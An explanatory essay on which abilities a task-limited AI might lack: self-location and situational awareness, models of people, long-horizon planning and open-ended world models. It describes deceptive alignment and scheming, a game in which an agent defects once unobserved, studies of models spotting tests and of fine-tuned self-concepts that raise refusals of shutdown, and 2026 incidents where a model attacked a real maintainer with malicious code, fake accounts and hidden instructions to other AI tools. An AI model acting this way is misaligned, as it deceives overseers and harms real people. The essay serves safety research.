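# Which cognitive abilities a task-limited AI should lack

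## What a task-limited AI is and why some abilities might be left out

A task-limited AI is an AI system built for a task bounded in space, time, knowledge and effort, with only the abilities that task needs. One such task is designing a molecule that blocks a particular enzyme. The system has to represent the shape of the enzyme's binding site, propose structures, estimate how tightly each would bind, and discard those that would poison the patient or that no laboratory could make. The task ends when a structure meets the specification.

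A general-purpose system given the same job has many abilities that designing a molecule barely uses. It can explain that it is a language model and how companies train such models, guess how the chemist who reads its answer will react, keep a project going through many stages, and discuss tax law. Some of its extra abilities help a little. A system that can tell what a chemist meant by a vague request wastes less of the chemist's time, and an ability to plan helps with working out the dozen steps for making the molecule. But most of the extra abilities go unused, and a dangerous system would need a few of them. Some researchers have therefore proposed building the molecule designer without those few.

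Four abilities come up most often as candidates for omission.

- A system may know about itself. Its *self-location* is its belief about which thing in the world it is, and where and when it is running. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge that it is an AI, how its developers train and test it, and which of these is happening now.
- It may contain a *human model*, meaning any part that represents how people think, judge or will react. *Behaviorism*, in this literature, is the rule that an AI shall not model other minds in predictively accurate detail.
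- It may plan over long horizons. The matching restriction is *myopia*, the property of choosing by near effects only, without weighing later or indirect ones.
- Its *world model*, the internal representation of its surroundings that it uses to predict, may be open-ended. *Domaining* would let it learn and reason only within the subject areas its task needs, each in its own compartment.

An older name for nearly the same kind of system is "task-directed AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an AGI that follows orders of limited scope, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. The opposite is a "Sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. A task that can be finished gives the system no reason to keep gathering resources, as it would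 have if more effort always improved its score slightly. Developers could also, in principle, limit the system's power to what its tasks require. The entry suggests that aiming for a task-directed system might reduce the safety problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

### Abilities, knowledge, propensities and means

A developer who does not want the molecule designer to manipulate its users can withhold any of four things. The first is an ability, such as predicting how a reader will respond. The second is a piece of knowledge, such as who the users are. The third is the propensity to manipulate, where a propensity is what a system tends to do with the abilities it has. The fourth is the means, which the system lacks if it can output only a file of atomic coordinates.

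Ability (or capability) means what a system can do at full effort, which its everyday behavior may not show. *Elicitation* means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Until someone has made a serious attempt at elicitation, an ability that never appears may be present but unused. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on deceptive AI, accepts that an ability to do harm creates a risk even in a model with no propensity (tendency) to do it, but treats that risk as being of a different order, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is a fair reason to work on propensities, but there is also a case for working on abilities, because later training or a malicious user can change a model's propensities, and testers may have misjudged them.

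The distinction between ability and knowledge is unclear. Situational awareness is mostly knowledge, but a system that reasons well can work out facts it wasn't given.

### How a model comes by its abilities

A modern system learns these abilities during training instead of having them programmed by hand. In *pretraining*, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numerical connections) predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After each guess, the training program adjusts the connections slightly to make the right answer more likely. The network learns whatever helps it predict, including a good deal about people, because people wrote most of the text. *Data filtering* removes chosen material from the pretraining text so that the network never learns it.

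*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as good answers to chemists' questions. It can change the model's behavior a lot while leaving most of what it learned earlier intact. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses some of its knowledge, often by fine-tuning it.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training strengthens the connections that led to high scores. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, describes current development as black-box trial and error, in which the system becomes good at the task but its developers can say little about how it does it. To leave an ability out of such a system, developers have to steer training away from an ability it might otherwise produce, which is much harder than omitting a component from a design.

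### The argument from necessary ingredients

An AI that designs molecules can hurt people by misjudging toxicity, even if it has no representation of people. Most of these proposals are motivated by a harm that requires more abilities, in which a system hides its aims until it can act on them.

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), describes step by step how an imaginary model called Alex could come to have reason to seize control. Alex learns a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make creative long-term plans. It also learns that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works, and something about its designers' psychology. Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so a deceptive answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one, and training pushes Alex to look safe while deceiving people when that raises its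 score. Later the company runs many copies of Alex in the outside world, and people lose track of what the copies are doing. At that point, seizing control serves almost any aim better than continuing to please people. Cotra's scenario assumes that companies race ahead with only the obvious precautions.

If Alex does not know that it is in training, it has no reason to behave differently there. Without a model of its evaluators, it cannot tell which deceptions they will miss, and without a goal beyond the current exercise, it has no reason to wait for a later opportunity. If it cannot plan, it cannot use good behavior now to gain control later. If the harm requires all four of these traits, removing any one should prevent it.

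*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) put the argument as a list of conditions, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), treats that paper as the canonical public statement. Its subject is "deceptive alignment", in which a trained system acts as if it shared its trainers' objective so that training will not alter the objective it really has. The paper proposes that three conditions must hold:

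1. The system has an objective that extends past the next change to its parameters.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually, because training stops or because of something it does.

Withholding situational awareness is meant to remove the condition that the AI models its selection process, and myopia is meant to remove the condition that it has a far-reaching objective. The same paper warns that hiding documents may not be enough to keep a system unaware. Humans worked out that evolution had shaped them, and the paper considers it very plausible that a trained system could discover the selection pressure on it in a similar way.

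Developers already use this reasoning in *inability safety cases*, structured arguments that a system could not do serious harm even if it had bad aims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents one for a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The claim is that causing unacceptable harm through scheming requires both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans, and that the model does not have both. The paper also includes the objection that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm.

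There is little evidence that these abilities are necessary for severe harm in general. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviewed the sources behind Google DeepMind's safety case and found they show that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety, but not that "basic" awareness is the right minimum for severe harm. The measurement studies among those sources do not establish where a danger threshold lies. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, sorts the relevant abilities into perceiving, planning and performing, but describes them as correlating with deception, which is a weaker relation than necessity. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that a model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone effectively in a short conversation. It advises developers to argue directly from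 what a model can do wherever possible, and to use arguments from missing sub-abilities as a supplement.

The argument is much stronger for the narrower harm of an AI biding its time. A system would hardly be able to wait for its overseers to lose control if it had no representation of overseers, control or the future.

### What imperfect removal buys

Several mediocre removals can prevent a harm more reliably than one fairly good removal, provided the harm needs every ability targeted and the removals fail independently. Suppose each removal fails in 20% of systems. If a harm needs two abilities and a developer tries to remove both, the harm stays possible only if both removals fail, which happens in 4% of systems (0.2 × 0.2). If the harm needs four abilities and the developer tries to remove them all, the figure falls to 0.16%.

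The benefit of a second removal depends on how independent the failures are. The chance that both removals fail is the chance that one fails, multiplied by the chance that the other fails in those same cases. If the first chance is 20% and the second is 50%, both fail in 10% of cases. If the second is 100%, both fail in 20% of cases, and the extra removal adds no protection. A common cause can produce something close to this. Suppose 15% of systems are so good at inference that they rebuild whatever their developers took out, and unrelated accidents make up the rest of each removal's 20% failure rate. Adding removals reduces only the failures caused by accidents, so two removals both fail in about 15.3% of cases, and four all fail in about 15.0%.

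The abilities seem likely to share a common cause when one general learner produces them all. In Cotra's scenario, a single training process gives Alex its planning, self-knowledge and grasp of human psychology. Carlsmith (2021) observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that training on large amounts of internet text is ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic position, and that a sophisticated system might infer one important fact from another that looked harmless. The abilities also overlap, and *AI Deception* describes situational awareness as combining self-knowledge, a world model and an understanding of other minds. This overlap could help, since damaging one ability may weaken related ones, but an ability that survives may also help restore the others.

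Using separate systems for separate tasks would make independence more believable, but only up to a point. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several modest programs. One proposes plans, another predicts earnings, and another checks whether a panel of judges would find a plan legal and ethical. Together the programs plan strategically, though none of them does so alone.

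### From stunting to a list of principles

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides the ways of controlling a very capable AI into limiting what it can do and shaping what it wants. One way to limit an AI is "stunting". John Danaher's account of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the examples of slow hardware, reduced memory and restricted data, such as giving an AI only facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom warned that too much stunting leaves ordinary dumb software, while too little leaves an AI that can overcome its handicap. Restricting data may not work either, because a narrow-looking dataset may imply facts about the wider world or bear on other fields in ways nobody has noticed, and a capable enough AI could work out a lot by reasoning alone. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, adds that stunting may only hold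 one AI back until somebody less careful builds an unrestricted one.

Bostrom's dilemma treats capability as roughly a single quantity. Carlsmith's 2021 report instead names three properties that make power-seeking by an AI a realistic concern. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of how the world works to choose and carry out plans that serve some objective. *Strategic awareness* means that this model captures reasonably well what gaining or keeping power would lead to. A strategically aware planner could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because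 its model covers only the game of Go.

Classifying proteins and translating languages do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at 2021 performance levels, so an AI built for such tasks could lack both. But Carlsmith gives three reasons why developers would build systems that have them. Both properties are useful for many tasks, the most efficient available way to automate a task may produce them even if the task does not require them, and they may emerge as byproducts of sophistication. Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight, but he is wary of pushing that argument too far. People have a poor record of arguing that an AI will need whatever ability humans use for a task, and self-driving cars manage with little big-picture understanding.

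Karnofsky sees the same ideas as a reason for hope and calls the approach "limited AI". Developers might leave certain information out of training, or build systems that are short-sighted, narrow (able to help with safety research but without knowledge of human psychology, for example), or given aims that are easy to satisfy. He contrasts training an AI to write the code a particular human would write with training it to write whatever code achieves a goal. The second AI is more likely to use unpredictable methods, but he guesses that it will get more done in a competitive world. The *competitiveness cost* of a limited AI is how much worse it is than an unrestricted rival in performance, price or speed. Karnofsky hopes limited systems will be good enough, for long enough, to help make less limited ones safe, but he notes that they might equally speed up work on more powerful AI.

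The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks the drawbacks are greater. In a discussion attached to the Arbital entry, he objects that making a system ask people for orders, when it could predict what they would say, adds little safety and puts the system at an enormous disadvantage. People would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical.

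The fullest statement of the restrictive approach is an installment of an online novel, written in an afternoon by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research. He announced it in 2022 in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* as a list of principles for a "Bounded Thing" that carries out a single task or class of tasks without destroying the world. (Corrigibility is, roughly, the property of letting people correct the system or switch it off.) *review planecrash* identifies the novel as *Planecrash*, or *Project Lawful*, which Yudkowsky wrote with a co-author under the pen name "lintamande". The list gives brief reasons for its design principles but no experiments, so it is an expert's sketch. In the novel, even the civilization that devised the principles thinks it unwise to build such a system except in an emergency.

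The list calls its basic engineering principle *taskishness*, which means that the whole task and every step inside it have limits. For example, the system lists ten members of a category rather than all of them, and it looks for a strategy until it finds one or five minutes run out. The list illustrates this with an enchanted broom ordered to fill a cauldron. Unless the orders say how long the cauldron must stay full, and that near-certainty is good enough, the broom has a reason to keep pouring and flood the workshop. Most of the other principles restrain how the system works. It settles for adequate solutions, avoids side effects, prefers ordinary methods to exotic ones, and builds off-switches into whatever it makes. Only behaviorism, myopia and domaining take abilities away. Under another principle, human operators carry out vital mental steps where they can manage them, which is one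 way to get a job done when the system lacks an ability the job needs.

Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky's post, thought such a list was at the wrong level of abstraction. He would rather know how the way a system is produced or operates makes it correctable. His objection is especially strong for leaving out abilities, because "does not model minds" describes a result without explaining how to train a system to achieve it.

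The table matches the four abilities to the proposals. It includes the "behaviorist genie", Arbital's name for a system that understands the material world very well but has little or no model of human minds. It has no row for Scientist AI, a rival proposal that would keep the abilities and remove the goals.

| Ability | Proposals that would remove it or rely on its absence |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of itself and its situation | Inability safety cases rely on its absence; Yudkowsky's list touches it only indirectly |
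| Models of other minds | Behaviorism in Yudkowsky's list; the behaviorist genie of Arbital; the "narrow" AI of Karnofsky |
| Long-horizon planning | Myopia in Yudkowsky's list; the "short-sighted" AI of Karnofsky |
| Open-ended world model | Domaining in Yudkowsky's list; Bostrom's stunting by restricted data |

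## Knowing that it exists and where it is

An AI's knowledge of itself can mean at least three things, and a system could have one without the others.

- It can know facts about AI systems in general, for example that companies train language models on text, that evaluators test them before release, or that a certain model runs in a data center in Mexico.
- It can hold the first-person belief "I am this system", which is the core of self-location.
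- It can tell whether the present moment belongs to training, to a test or to ordinary use.

These kinds of knowledge can occur separately. A machine-learning textbook contains many of the general facts but has no beliefs. A patient waking from an anesthetic knows who they are but may not know whether the operation has happened yet. Different methods of omission also suit different kinds of knowledge. Removing documents from the training data can remove general facts, but a model's ability to recognize a test depends partly on clues in the test itself.

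The first-person belief does not follow from any list of general facts. Suppose a company runs two identical copies of a molecule designer, one in Mexico and one in Finland, on the same request. Each copy could store the same complete description of the world, including both copies' hardware and everything they compute, but nothing in it would identify either copy as "me". The philosopher David Lewis made this point in 1979 with two imaginary gods who know every fact about their world but not which of the two they are. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the point to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is".

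In practice, the gap is easier to cross than this suggests. A system that has even one first-person belief, such as "I am reading this request now", can match it against the description. If only the Mexican copy received that request today, the system can conclude that it is the Mexican copy. Removing facts about data centers would make this harder, but a designer who wants no self-location at all has to prevent that first-person belief. Chatbot developers instead fine-tune a model to answer as "I", and the instructions at the start of a conversation often state what it is.

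### What it is worth to recognize deployment

The online post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a decision rule for agents that ignore their influence on other agents. It includes a small problem that shows how much an AI could gain from recognizing that it has been deployed, meaning put to real use. In the "(N,M)-deception problem", an agent goes through N training occasions, where an overseer watches it, and then M deployment occasions, where nobody does. On each occasion it either cooperates or defects. Cooperating gives no reward and moves the agent to the next occasion. Defecting in training gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while defecting in deployment gives a reward of 4. The agent forgets each occasion as it leaves, so it cannot work out where it is by counting.

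Take one training occasion and one deployment occasion. An agent that cannot tell them apart has to defect with the same probability, q, on both. It defects in training with probability q and gets 1. With probability 1 − q it gets through to deployment, where it defects with probability q and gets 4. Its expected payoff is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × q × 4 = 5q − 4q²

The slope of this curve is 5 − 8q, so the payoff peaks at q = 5/8, where it is 25/16, or about 1.56. At that value, the overseer catches the agent in training in 62.5% of runs. The agent reaches deployment and defects there in 23.4% of runs, and it never defects in the other 14.1%. An agent that can tell training from deployment cooperates in the first, defects in the second and gets 4 every time.

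(The post gives 1/3 as the usual answer for the probability of defecting. That figure belongs to an older puzzle, the absent-minded driver, in which the first exit pays 0, the second pays 4 and driving past both pays 1. It does not fit the payoffs here.)

Even partial knowledge of its situation helps an agent a lot. If the agent guesses its situation correctly 80% of the time and defects whenever it guesses "deployment", its expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.76, and the overseer catches it in only 20% of runs.

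An agent's inability to tell training from deployment protects people mainly when a large share of the occasions it cannot tell apart have an overseer. With nine training occasions and one deployment occasion, such an agent does best by defecting about a third of the time, and overseers catch it in 97% of runs. With one training occasion and nine deployment occasions, it does best by defecting a quarter of the time, and overseers catch it in 25% of runs. Developers can raise the overseen share by running many tests that look like real use, or by watching real use more closely. Tests alone may not be enough, because a popular product handles far more requests than any testing program.

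The agent in this problem knows that training and deployment exist, that it is the one going through them, and what the payoff of each choice is. It lacks only the ability to tell which of the two it is in. If it didn't believe that it was the one going through them, it would have no reason to work out a strategy for itself, and some proposals target that belief.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

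An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Byrnes proposed one that would learn to predict hidden pieces of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet, and would build a world model with no concept of "me" in the process. Byrnes calls a system *self-unaware* if its world model gives no special status to the system, its parts, or the consequences of its actions. Such an oracle might learn from news stories that a research project is using a particular supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it was that project. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent does not meet this definition, because it represents its own actions as a special kind of thing.

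This oracle does not represent itself as something that receives questions, so a simple program would instead search its world model for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and write the result to disk. The scenario might describe a university scientist who combines two existing therapies, and people could then try the combination. They would need follow-up queries about the treatment's effects on lifespan, cells and the environment, because a scenario can leave out something vital. Byrnes imagines asking for a world in which "cancer is cured" and getting the events that lead up to a plague that kills everyone.

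Repeated use makes things harder because, if the cure makes the news, the oracle learns about itself from the outside, as it does about everything else. A query about Alzheimer's disease might then return a scenario in which scientists in Mexico get the treatment from their self-unaware oracle. The answer would depend on the oracle's imperfect guess about what that oracle, which it doesn't recognize as itself, would say, including whether it would be manipulative. Byrnes thought the oracle was very unlikely to guess that it would be, but suggested asking for a scenario in which the inventors have no access to any AI oracle.

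Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but that nobody knows how to build one. A system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Shah thought that a scaled-up language model, one of Byrnes's examples of a self-unaware system, could well become self-aware, and did not see how anyone could tell in advance whether it would.

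Byrnes withdrew two claims from the original post. The first was that any deterministic computation is self-unaware, because its correct result is the same wherever it runs. But a conventional reinforcement-learning agent can also be a deterministic computation. The second was that Solomonoff induction is a clear example of a self-unaware system. This idealized method, which no real computer can run, searches every computable way of predicting the data and favors the simple ones. Byrnes later noted that the search selects a prediction program, and it is not obvious whether that program is self-unaware. Similarly, the procedure that trains a neural network may have no concept of itself, but developers can infer little from this about the network it produces.

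Another commenter suggested that an oracle would stay unaware if its data contained no trace of its own influence, but doubted that anyone could clean data so thoroughly. The commenter had worked at an advertising-data company that removed personal details to the legal standard, and the staff later found they could still narrow each record down to three people on average. Byrnes answered that an AI can learn how its decisions affect the world only if it has a record of its own internal operations and can see what they lead to. Byrnes would cut off only the record, and saw this as a problem of secure hardware and software design. That seems plausible for a hand-built system whose programmers can label some variables as "self-knowledge" and isolate them, but a trained network has no such labels.

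Even if an AI could be kept unaware of itself, it might still act in ways that preserve it. The same commenter pointed out that evolution has no concept of itself and still produces things that persist, spread and gather resources. An AI without self-awareness couldn't reason "if they switch me off, I fail", but a selection process could still happen to favor self-preserving outputs.

### Predictions that make themselves true

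A system that doesn't know it exists can still affect what it predicts. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail as a result. If developers score forecasts for accuracy after the public has read them, training favors forecasts that come true because people read them, even if no part of the system intends this.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a reward that removes this pressure without requiring the system to be ignorant of anything. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, random share of occasions, called erasures, an automated system hides the answer, waits to see what happens and scores the oracle on how close it came. On all other occasions the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and then people read the answer. The reward is

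R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity to be predicted (say, a company's share price in three months), o is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, such as minus the squared error, so the oracle gets its best expected score by reporting the true expected value of F. Under this reward, the best answer is the expected value of F if nobody sees the answer. The oracle would get no reward for a message that led readers to release it, because the reward is always zero when people read the answer.

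Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i. When the public saw it, the profit was 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the forecast. A company with a baseline of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the public saw a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw the forecasts. A network scored on published forecasts would move toward forecasting 10.5 for the same company, the only forecast that would equal the resulting profit (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5).

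The design has drawbacks. The oracle answers a slightly different question from the one people usually care about, and it learns only from erasures. An automated system has to be able to check the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment in the erased cases. The operators also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might expect that and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. And the safety argument holds only if the oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote, which a trained network might not do.

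### What current models know about their situation

Current language models have a fair amount of self-awareness. Most recent studies concern *evaluation awareness*, the ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model which kind it was looking at, using the questions that worked best for that model. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best. The highest score came from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

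The same study found two biases in earlier measurements. Using one fixed set of questions for every model understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. In scores on real-use transcripts, 11.25% of the variation came from differences in which model produced the transcript, since all the judges found Claude's transcripts more lifelike than those of GPT or Gemini. Differences between models in older studies may therefore partly reflect how researchers collected the data.

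A model may recognize a test only when asked, or may think about being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. When testers asked afterward, Opus 4.5 identified the interaction as a test 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who counted only those mentions would have concluded that awareness was declining.

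Examining a model's internal activity does not yet solve this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading this activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But a model might register a difference between the two sets without treating any particular prompt as a test. To check individual cases, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to print a section sign (§) whenever it recognized a test and not to mention testing in its written reasoning. They then tried ten classifiers of the same kind and two other families of methods, but none could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity.

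The latest models suspect tests very often. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is strong evidence that the model thinks about tests, but weaker evidence that it can tell them from real use. An agent that always suspects a test is no better at choosing when to misbehave than one that never does. That ability depends on how much more often a model suspects a test during tests than during ordinary work.

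The effect on behavior is also unclear. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated behavioral audits, reviewers with access to the model's internals found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or nothing on whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness may be several partly related phenomena, which fits this mixed evidence better than a single property that a model has or lacks.

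Some clues about training might come from a model's own internal activity rather than from text. Researchers at LawZero, the organization where Yoshua Bengio is developing Scientist AI, interfered with the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a passage. They either switched off some of the activity, as a training technique called dropout does, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when running a finished model. The models easily picked out the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to tell the two disturbances apart after a few examples. One model, Qwen3-32B, had some success even without examples, and did better as the disturbance got stronger. The researchers raise the possibility of a "training awareness" signal that does not depend on the data. If a model could use such a signal, filtering documents would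 not remove it. The experiment falls well short of showing that a model does use one, since the researchers created the disturbances on purpose and asked about them in multiple-choice questions.

The first-person belief seems quite easy to change. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five openly available models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five meanings of "I". The dialogues stated only what "I" refers to and when that thing would end, with no preferences, values or plans. Hao and Ho then gave the models scenarios in which a maintainer proposes to end one thing, such as a running process or a set of parameters, while everything else stays the same. They also asked the models whether to approve an exact copy of their own deployment that would bring no practical benefit. Before fine-tuning, the models approved such a copy 15% of the time.

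| What "I" refers to | Change in refusals to end that thing (percentage points) | Approval of copying its own deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The file of trained parameters | +45 | 53% |
| The running process | +52 | 24% |
| The whole model family | +27 | 42% |
| The goal | +8 | 43% |
| The preferences | +24 | 45% |

The models became less resistant to some changes. Refusals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons when a proposal would end something the model had not learned to identify with. Models that identified with something copyable also became more willing to accept a shutdown if an identical copy would continue the work. In a scenario about building a successor, the original models made the successor a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so 43% to 48% of the time, although they could have built one that followed the operator.

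*Lessons from a Chimp* gives reasons to be careful with results like these. It compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers saw human abilities in chimpanzees partly because they were looking for them. It criticizes scheming research for relying on striking anecdotes, often lacking proper control conditions, and describing behavior in terms of beliefs and desires that the evidence does not establish. Hao and Ho did have controls, and the refusals closely followed the trained meaning of "I". But their models picked labeled options in short stories, and a model trained on "I end when this file is gone" may just be continuing a familiar kind of story about a character facing death. The study also trained each variant only once. It does show that a few thousand plain sentences about identity can change a model's answers about shutdown and copying,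 so if developers don't specify what "I" means, the model may end up with a meaning they did not choose.

### Taking AI out of the training data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed in 2023 that developers remove machine-learning and alignment research from training data. A model would then know less about how people build, train and oversee systems like itself. The proposal targets general facts, so the model could still learn from fine-tuning or its instructions that it is an AI. But it might have little idea that evaluators read its reasoning or plant fake opportunities to misbehave.

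Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the first half of this experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove general discussion of AI and stories about sinister artificial minds. The list flagged 9.30% of the main pretraining data and 7.88% of the higher-quality data used in the last stage. They replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others to keep the amount of text the same.

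They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. On scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts about AI safety, the unfiltered model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On scenarios drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40% and 22%. After further training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general benchmarks, against 0.49 for the unfiltered one. But those benchmarks test things like factual recall and arithmetic, so they would hardly show a loss of skill at AI research.

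Adding text worked better than removing it. When Tice and colleagues kept the ordinary discussion of AI and added about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well under pressure, misaligned choices fell to 9% on the article questions and 6% on the textbook questions. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the article figure from 45% to 51% and left the textbook figure at 40%. They suggest that the filtered model had seen almost no examples, good or bad, of an AI facing a high-stakes choice.

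These results provide little evidence about whether Millidge's proposal would make a model unaware of its situation. The study measured which options models tend to pick and never tested whether the filtered model knew less about itself. The researchers deliberately left basic knowledge of AI unfiltered, and they began every question by telling the model what it was. The models were also too small for strategic deception, so the study could not show whether ignorance would prevent it. Tice and colleagues think filtering may still be worthwhile in future training for details such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since those could help a model work out when somebody is watching. This would remove much less than filtering out all AI research, and would presumably have fewer drawbacks.

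### The case for keeping the ability

A system that does not know its limits will do badly and may do harm. An AI that designs molecules should be able to report that its toxicity estimates are poor for compounds unlike the ones it learned from. An assistant should know that its information stops at a certain date. A system can hold some of this knowledge in the third person. For example, the molecule designer can use a table of its error rates for each class of compound without recognizing that it is the system the table describes.

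Knowledge of effects is harder to supply in this form. An agent that deletes files needs to know which machine its commands reach and who depends on it, and a forecaster meant to allow for the public's reaction needs to know that the public will read the forecast. Byrnes also saw trouble in extending self-unawareness from oracles to agents, because a self-unaware agent would start to model itself from the outside and adjust its behavior to that model, with results that are hard to predict.

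Several incidents in 2026 seem to support giving AIs more situational awareness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

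In a separate incident in July, AISI was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created several fake accounts to press that person into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise.

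*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested whether the simplest explanation for the model's harmful behaviour was right, namely that it was wrong about where it was and would not have attacked if it had understood its situation better. The researchers took the model's own summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a safe simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked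 in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, and the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on an approach and then reaches whatever conclusion permits it.

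So "wrongly believed it was in a simulation" may overstate how much the belief contributed to the attack. The model could draw the right conclusion but failed to act on it, and more situational awareness would not obviously fix that. Mythos 5 also correctly believed it was in a test, but was wrong about how far the test extended. A system with no concept of tests could not have used that excuse, although it might have attacked anyway, as models in these experiments often did without considering harm at all.

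The incidents are therefore at least as strong an argument against partial awareness as they are for full awareness. They are also poor evidence about a task-limited AI, which would not normally have access to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues treat better alignment as only one remedy and say it is essential to build test environments in which a model could not cause outside harm even if it tried. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

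## Modelling people and other agents

Deceiving an overseer requires some *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. In this literature, a "human model" can also be something cruder, such as a program that predicts from past ratings whether a person will approve of an answer.

### The behaviorist genie

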